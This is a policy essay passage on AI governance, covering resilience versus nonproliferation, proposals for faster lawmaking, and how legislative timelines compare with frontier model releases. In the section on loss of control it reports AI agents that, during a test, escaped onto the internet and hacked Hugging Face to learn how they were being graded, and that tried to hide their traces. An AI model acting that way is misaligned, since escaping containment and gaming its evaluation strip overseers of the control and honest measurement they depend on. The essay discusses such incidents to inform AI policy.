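Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to that danger is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, contain and recover from harm, wherever the harm starts. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. A government can analyse risks in advance or take precautions against them, but Narayanan and Kapoor think both suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. A government can also make companies pay for harm afterwards, but courts may be unable to establish what caused it. The fourth way is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from harms the government cannot predict.

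They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- Measures to protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. These would also help with the slower social harms that the normal technology view treats as more important than catastrophes.
- Measures to build knowledge and skill. A government could fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts and require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent.
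- Defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI.
- Measures to spread AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, because they would help even if the normal technology view is wrong. They hoped that people with very different expectations of AI could agree on these policies, and by September 2025 they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. The fourth group is a gamble, because open models would make society more resilient if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

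Resilience eases the pacing problem because a good defence need not refer to any particular model. For example, a law could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The screening applies whether a terrorist got instructions from this year's model, next year's or a textbook, so the legislature does not have to amend the law after each release. The legislature still has to pass the law, however, and the screening software may need updating if AI helps people design dangerous sequences that it does not recognise.

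### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain a powerful AI capability, for example through export controls on chips, licences to build advanced models and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such policies can't work for long. Many organisations have published the knowledge needed to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper. Inspectors might be able to watch a few giant data centres, but not every computer that could train a model once costs fall. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. Enforcement would have to become harsher each year to keep the same capability scarce.

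They also think nonproliferation creates its own dangers. If a few companies supply all the models, many products depend on each one, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses it. They compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on keeping a capability scarce may also neglect its other defences, and a single theft of model weights would then leave it exposed.

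They also don't expect much from training models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who plans to trick a company's employee can ask a model to summarise public profiles, then to write a friendly email. Neither request is harmful in itself or shows what the email is for. A filter on the company's mail server is better placed to catch the email. For biological weapons, they would put the barriers where an attacker has to buy materials and equipment. Restrictions on models can also hurt defenders. Google, for instance, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software so that programmers could fix them.

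This argument is stronger against relying on a capability to stay scarce than against a short delay. A few months of restricted access will not keep a capability from criminals for good, but software companies could use the time to fix the flaws that a new model finds. By 2026 the authors accepted this in their next essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run and that well-run testing before release could give defenders more time.

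### Attackers do not wait for adoption

That essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages had risen even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. But Thompson was much more worried about safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" regulations to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

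Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had always made two separate arguments. The first is that jobs change slowly because firms adopt AI slowly. The second is that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They wrote that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had already separated the economic argument from the safety argument in 2025, and many readers, like Thompson, found the first useful but the second unconvincing.

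If AI changes employment over decades, a legislature can watch what happens, pass a law and amend it. For misuse, it has only the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most, which is too short for a legislature to notice a new danger, write a statute and bring it into force. Defences have to be in place beforehand, so the normal technology view makes some laws more urgent. Those laws would apply to DNA suppliers, software makers and hospitals, with fewer restrictions on AI developers.

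Slow adoption can even make misuse worse, because whatever delays a hospital's use of AI in its ordinary work also delays its use of AI to defend itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply with the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws faster than any human. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet years were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that AI may upset the balance again. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now. The history they cite shows that defenders can eventually catch up, but in the meantime an attack on a power grid could do far more damage than an attack on a shopping site.

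### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson had not defined "extraordinary" intervention, so Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on its developer, although a criminal would do the damage.
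- It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations, executive orders or similar powers.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and call chip export controls modest. A statute requiring a licence for each new model would have the first two marks, but not the third if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way. The US Commerce Department's demand in June 2026 that Anthropic get a licence before giving foreigners access to two models came close to having all three.

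Supporters of following adoption fear that each restriction will lead to another. Limits on closed models achieve little while open models are only months behind, so a government serious about keeping advanced AI scarce would also have to restrict open models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a dangerous export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of digital security, including online banking. But supporters admit that the public has accepted new government powers at other times, as when the FBI expanded its surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

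Their scale measures how much an intervention reduces liberty and democratic control but not the danger it would prevent, so the scale alone cannot show that the loss is too great.

### Why governments have not invested in resilience

One objection is that governments have had years to invest in resilience and have done little, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree. By May 2026, the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

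Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way American government works. Resilience needs Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get warnings quickly to thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities. Too many people can block such work, and too many procedures slow it down. A president can much more easily act alone against a few AI companies, for example under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry. Many people also find that approach satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan would still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, since the country will need it for later technologies too. They warn that if governments don't, events will force them into harsher, less effective measures.

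This explains the neglect but gives little reason to expect it to end soon. A fair comparison weighs the resilience a government would actually build against the restrictions it would actually enforce. If Congress will not pay for hospital security, delaying a dangerous model by a few months may be the only protection hospitals get. But the same weak government would have to run a nonproliferation regime, which Kapoor and Narayanan say gets harder every year. Ohm makes a different objection in the Jotwell review, where he argues that they rely too much on resilience and say too little about the power of the companies and investors who profit from AI.

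### Loss of control and a new institute

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during a test. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The harm came from a developer's own evaluation, without any adoption by customers, and the 2025 essay had treated such evaluations as a minor concern.

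In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also propose standards for how these companies organise and control their work, as a key way to "pace the frontier". Such duties would apply before anyone outside the company uses a model, so on this point they have moved towards those who want law to follow the frontier.

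They remain more optimistic than most of those people. They argue that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that more investment could let control keep up with capability. They also think that dangerous behaviour will appear in weak forms before it can cause a catastrophe. The agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from able to do serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes only from incidents that somebody noticed, which would exclude any agent that hid its traces well.

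In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, including Rishi Bommasani, founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research institute. They start from four beliefs: advanced AI is a transformative technology with large potential benefits; human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability does; institutions provide stability but need serious reform; and resilience, still the most neglected defence against AI risks, must become central.

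STABL compares views on AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. In its view, many AI executives take the first seriously but give little weight to the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the models down. Other people see the obstacles clearly and want to preserve them, for example by keeping self-driving cars off the road even where they are safer than human drivers. STABL wants to take both seriously by reforming institutions so that they can adopt useful AI faster and better withstand harmful uses. This gives regulators less reason to assume that slow institutions are protection enough.

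Recursive self-improvement could still upset the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. STABL therefore plans to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, whose quality cannot be checked automatically. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The founders plan to repeat the tests with each improvement in models.

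## Proposals that keep both options open or make the law itself faster

People who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on what governments should do in the meantime. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine that the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini first drafted. It grew out of a workshop where members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

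### Normal until strong AGI

Both groups accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They picture strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans. Before then, when AI takes over one part of a job, the remaining parts limit how fast the whole job gets done. If AI wrote all the code for an experiment, researchers would still have to choose the experiment and wait for the result, so research would speed up, but not dramatically.

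Strong AGI would remove this limit because it could take over the remaining parts. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if someone builds and deploys it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

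The two groups also agree on many policies. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to hire people who can track both capabilities and adoption. They would not let today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons on its own. They think it would be dangerous for a company's models to improve rapidly in secret, so they want governments to watch for this and companies to publish capability trends and safety incidents quickly. Audits during training apply before anyone adopts a model, so Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted some duties at the frontier well before the Hugging Face attack.

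The two groups in the Asterisk essay agree on what governments should look for, but not on how to respond if they find it. Their largest disputes are still whether recursive self-improvement would bring an explosion in capability, and whether people could control a strong AGI that was not aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards would help, but the *AI 2027* team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman. If the *AI 2027* team is right, audits and disclosure would not be enough, and a government might have to stop companies from building such a system. The essay does not name a capability at which a government should restrict development, or take a position on licences or open-weight models.

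Strong AGI would also make a poor legal trigger. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people might not know whether someone had built AGI even after the fact. The two camps promised to develop measures that would show early which future was coming, but their expectations have since moved further apart. In 2025 they all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but by November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert by 2029 above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

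### What Winter and Bullock would build now

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality for this kind of uncertainty. They argue that a government should avoid overregulating AI now, while building the ability to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. They assume that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that its military importance will make some government oversight necessary, and that preparing for it takes years.

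They would build these powers and capacities now:

- Access to information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive matters, such as test results and security measures, to a federal agency. Auditors would later check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them.
- Protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects reports of catastrophic risk only from employees whose job is to manage such risks.
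- A larger federal testing body with a permanent legal basis. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the American equivalent gets.
- Expert staff, including a reserve of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency.
- Security standards to stop foreign states from stealing model weights. Delaying a model's release achieves little if another country already has a copy.
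- Secure channels for sharing information between agencies and with allied governments.
- Flexible rules, such as if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

They would also keep state AI laws in force until Congress has a replacement. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if it banned state rules first, the country could go years without state or federal AI rules.

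The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify a measure's cost. They don't extend this reasoning to rules that slow innovation, because AI's benefits might be as large as its risks. A powerful AI could, for example, prevent a pandemic. Their case against heavier rules therefore depends on how large those benefits are, which they admit they can judge only roughly, based on most new technologies having done more good than harm in the long run.

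They compare waiting with the early history of nuclear weapons. Detailed rules would have been foolish before anyone was developing the bomb, but nobody now thinks private citizens should be free to buy one. A government that had not prepared would probably regulate in a hurry, and harshly or badly. They argue that heavy regulation now would risk repeating the mistake of the 1992 home-taping law, and that research would continue in authoritarian states anyway. They also think their own measures are easier to pass than a ban on frontier AI, which they gave no realistic chance in April 2026.

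### Who decides when to act

Critics may worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures only gather information or build expertise, and that elected officials would oversee the agencies. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers or that everyone will agree on when AI is dangerous enough to regulate.

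A testing body creates political pressure on a government without legally committing it to anything. If official testers report that a model can help someone build a weapon, ministers will find it harder to do nothing. An if-then commitment goes further, because the rule applies once its condition is met. The government can then respond faster, but it loses some flexibility.

A reader of Bullock's article said that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem, and evidence from late 2026 supports this. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. In the same month, Kapoor and colleagues described a growing gap between AI's quick progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its slower progress on open-ended work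 such as research. Expert staff would help a government weigh such evidence. But if the first clear sign came only months before a disaster, experts alone could not stop a company. The government would need a conditional rule already in force, or it would have to use emergency powers.

Winter and Bullock decline to propose wider emergency powers because a government could use control over AI to keep itself in power or punish opponents. They cite the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries against an American company because of its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Testing laboratories and expert staff are much less useful for repression than the power to seize a model, though an agency holding confidential reports on a company's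 security could still leak or misuse them.

A later government can also dismantle what an earlier one built. Congress had its own technology advisers until 1995, when House Speaker Newt Gingrich got rid of them (Moran 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*). The federal AI testing centre has survived, but Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, while the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

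### Deadlines with a default

Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter *AI Accountability Project*, wants to change how Congress makes law. Congress has often passed vague laws and left independent agencies to interpret them. She thinks this process was already slow and open to industry influence before the Supreme Court weakened it. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of the law, and the president can now fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

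She proposes writing companies' main duties into the statute itself, drawing on several bills and plans from November 2026. One would require the biggest AI companies to have a reliable way to shut down their strongest models. Another would have independent testers check models before release or broad internal use and make developers liable for foreseeable injuries. A third would ban recursive self-improvement.

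Experts would still set the technical standards, but by a deadline. A plan by Senator Mark Kelly gives federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Kornbluh would add default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste.

If the default bans the release of any model above a certain capability until the agency publishes its standards, companies that might otherwise gain from delay will want the agency to finish. But if the default is weaker than the standards they expect, they have a reason to slow the agency down. Legislators also have to write the default before the experts have done their work, so it may be crude.

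Six months would be very fast for an American agency. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles that took three years and changed one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. An AI agency could face the same demands, and a company could ask a court to throw out standards the agency had rushed.

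Kornbluh's approach works better than radical optionality when warnings are late or disputed, because most of its duties apply whether or not anyone agrees that the danger has arrived. It also commits the government much more. If the danger never appears, companies will have paid for tests and safeguards they did not need.

Kornbluh would give a new AI agency its own source of funding, which would protect it from budget cuts but not from a president who dismissed its leaders. In June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed the president to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On the same day it ruled in favour of a Federal Reserve official, but on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). It would be risky to assume that an AI agency could get similar protection.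 Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the law, so that a president who favoured the industry could not simply ignore it. This could lead to many more lawsuits, and Caputo thinks litigation is one reason agencies have become so slow.

Congress would still have to pass the statute. Any bill must also survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. Other proposals try to speed up Congress. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, recommends a special committee with members from both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants a bipartisan commission and cites the 9/11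 Commission as an example of rapid consensus. But that commission published its report in July 2004, almost three years after the attacks.

### Regulatory debt

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares the government's difficulties to technical debt in software. Technical debt comes from shortcuts that get a product out on time but make every later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries, instead of passing suitable ones. One example is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations that gave other companies no rule to follow.

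Much of the debt is older than today's AI, because the United States never properly regulated the big technology companies' markets in personal data, cloud computing, search and app stores. AI developers now get data and computing power from those markets and reach their users through them. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but think such rules would leave most of these problems unsolved. They want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. The agency would therefore regulate both frontier models and the markets through which people adopt AI.

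Ramzanali and Lenhart don't think industry can do this job itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and several other technology executives praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so an AI version would need similar laws and a similar supervisor.

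The comparison with software has limits. An old law can suit a new technology, and the AI Now Institute notes that the FTC has explained how its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI. The institute adds that a new agency would need clear boundaries and might have to take over work from existing agencies. Programmers can stop adding features while they rewrite their code, but AI companies will not stop releasing models while Congress reorganises the government. If warning signs come late, a broad agency may still be hiring staff. A president who can fire the agency's leaders would also have several ways to pressure a company, since the same officials would oversee its safety tests, use of data and market power. Congress could reduce both problems by passing narrow testing duties first and leaving the larger reorganisation until later.

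AI might also make agencies faster. Caputo argues that courts and legislators cannot easily understand expert decisions, so they demand records and procedures, which pile up. Agencies could use AI to sort through public comments, and courts could use it to find the assumptions behind a decision. Each agency would have to document how it tested and updated its AI systems, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited those systems properly. Broughel (2026) objects in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions unless their incentives change. An agency might publish its AI safety standards within six months, with a record thorough enough to satisfy a court, and still choose the wrong safeguards.

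## How long laws take and how often frontier models appear

Recent AI laws have taken between one and nearly seven years from proposal until their main duties took effect. Between March 2025 and June 2026, a new model took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) about every seven weeks. Companies therefore release several generations of frontier models in the time one law takes. This mismatch, known as the pacing problem, does not prove that a law is missing because legislatures are slow. Some legislatures moved quickly when they wanted to, and European lawmakers passed one of the quickest recent laws in order to postpone duties.

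### Two European timetables

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and then the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to make decisions about staff, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, six years and seven months after the Commission's proposal. Companies that build high-risk AI into products such as toys and medical devices have until August 2028.

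The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone high-risk duties would have begun. The AI Act took about five times as long to go from proposal to entry into force.

Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because European standards bodies were late in finishing the technical standards for high-risk AI, which companies use to show that they comply. Part of the delay therefore arose after the legislature had finished its work. The wait may be longer still for systems already in use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties will cover a stand-alone system sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date.

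### American states and Congress

American states have been faster. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in February 2024. The legislature passed it within seven months, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. That was 12 months after SB 53 was introduced and 23 months after SB 1047 was.

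New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Illinois legislature sent its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June 2026, and he signed it ten days later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the largest developers do not have to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits until January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

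| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties apply | Time from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Digital Omnibus, new bans | November 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 | 12 months |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | None |
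| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months from signing |

Congress has not passed a comparable law, although its members have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the most ambitious House proposal, a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, they and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte, its sponsor, said that Congress had to make sure regulation "keeps pace" with AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte,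 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

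A federal statute might not create enforceable duties immediately, because an agency might first have to write the detailed rules. If that took three years, like the air-quality revision Caputo describes, a statute passed in 2027 would produce enforceable duties in about 2030.

### How often companies release frontier models

How often frontier models appear depends on which models count as frontier. Companies also release small, cheap versions of their models, and counting all of them would make the frontier seem to move faster than it does. The table below covers January 2025 to mid-August 2026 and includes a model only if its ECI score was higher than any earlier model's from the same company. The release dates and scores come from data Epoch AI published in September 2026.

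| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 21 Jan 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | o3-pro, 10 Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update), 5 Jun 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 |
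| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 Mar 2026 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 Apr 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | | |
| Median gap: 63 days | Median gap: 56 days | Median gap: 93 days |

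A company typically beat its own best model every two or three months. Across the three companies, the median gap between consecutive releases in the table was about 17 days.

A stricter count includes only models that beat every earlier model from any company. The 11 that qualify are all eight OpenAI models in the table, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The median gap between these records was 48 days, and the longest was 61. This count is the better measure for the pacing problem because a company that only catches up with its rivals does not advance the frontier.

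The companies have kept announcing new models since August. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra by early September, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about a week and roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

### How far the frontier moves while lawmakers work

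The record score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Earlier kinds of models had improved by about 6 points a year.

The latest results are above this trend. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. The trend line stood at about 168 when Fable 5.2 came out, so the model reached its score roughly five months earlier than the trend predicted. The score is at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the next record, and a single result there could be chance. The comparison is slightly uncertain because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, as the website Globaia notes.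 If later models stay this far above the line, the estimate of 14 points a year will be too low.

At 14 points a year, the frontier should have moved nearly 10 points during the 250 days between the proposal of the Digital Omnibus and its entry into force:

14 × 250/365 ≈ 9.6

The recorded scores agree closely with this. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, the day before the Commission made its proposal. When the Omnibus entered into force, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, which was 9.4 points higher. That increase is nearly half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Five models had set new records in the meantime.

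Lawmakers delayed the stand-alone high-risk duties by 16 months. At the same rate, the frontier moves almost 19 points in that time, so the delay matters more than the time it took to negotiate.

The calculation for the AI Act uses two rates because progress used to be slower. Epoch AI's estimates for the period before reasoning models range from 6 to about 8 points a year. The Act took about 3.3 years to get from proposal to entry into force, so capabilities rose by roughly 20 to 26 points in that time. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The stand-alone high-risk duties apply three years and four months after entry into force, which adds about 47 points at the faster rate of 14 points a year. The total is around 70 points, most of it after the Act entered into force.

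*The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites two studies that found AI capabilities doubling about every four months since 2024. On that scale, models became four times as capable while the EU negotiated the Omnibus, which sounds much more dramatic than a 10-point gain. But neither figure measures danger. A model that scores 10 points higher might be a little better at everything, or might be the first that can break into a power company's network.

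### What the comparison leaves out

Some new models barely improve on earlier ones, so counting releases can overstate how much a legislature has missed. When o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro came out, each beat the previous record by less than half a point, well within the index's margin of error. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, released that April.

High scores also do not guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. For laws about AI in the workplace, 10 points on the ECI may therefore overstate how much has changed. These results are less reassuring about misuse, because a model can be useful to an attacker without meeting that standard.

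In other respects, release dates make the frontier look slower than it is. Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Mythos model in April 2026, and the White House was concerned enough about the model's hacking ability to consider government review of new models before release. Anthropic's big advance does not show up in public release dates until June, when Fable 5 came out. Companies also use some models internally before anyone outside can test them.

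The comparison's largest weakness is that a law can cover models that did not exist when legislators wrote it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the companies in the table have released most of their record-setting models since then. The EU did not have to amend the Act for any of them. If a law requires developers to assess each new model for serious risks, more frequent releases mean more assessments but not more legislation.

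The wording has to be general enough, though, and lawmakers may not know what it needs to cover. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify" the draft, as CSIS put it. Supporters of following the frontier can point out that one product made the draft outdated before it became law. Their opponents can reply that slow negotiations gave lawmakers time to fix it. If the EU had finished the Act in 18 months, it would have come out just before ChatGPT, with no rules for the models behind it, and lawmakers would have had to amend it.

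Critics of SB 1047 argued that its fixed threshold would go out of date, so the law would cover routine AI development and miss smaller models with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Passing the law sooner would not have helped, because the fault would be in how it was written.

The time between an unexpected development and the first duty that covers it is a more useful measure than the number of models released while a bill is negotiated. For general-purpose models in the EU, this was 32 months, from ChatGPT's release to August 2025. The Omnibus is a quicker example. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the European Parliament added a ban during the negotiations, which was not in the Commission's text, on AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission's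 proposal. Parliament could add it to an amending law that was already under negotiation and had a firm deadline, so a new bill might well have taken longer.

SB 53 also took about a year, so even willing lawmakers seem to need around 12 months. In that time, the frontier moves about 14 points and seven or eight models set new records. Twelve months is also much longer than the few months Kapoor and Narayanan estimated for the adaptation buffer.

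### Delay or political choice

Some AI bills fail for reasons other than slow procedure. California's legislature approved SB 1047 within seven months, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which imposes lighter duties, became law a year later. CSIS found a similar pattern across state bills, where the strictest have failed and those closer to what companies already do have passed.

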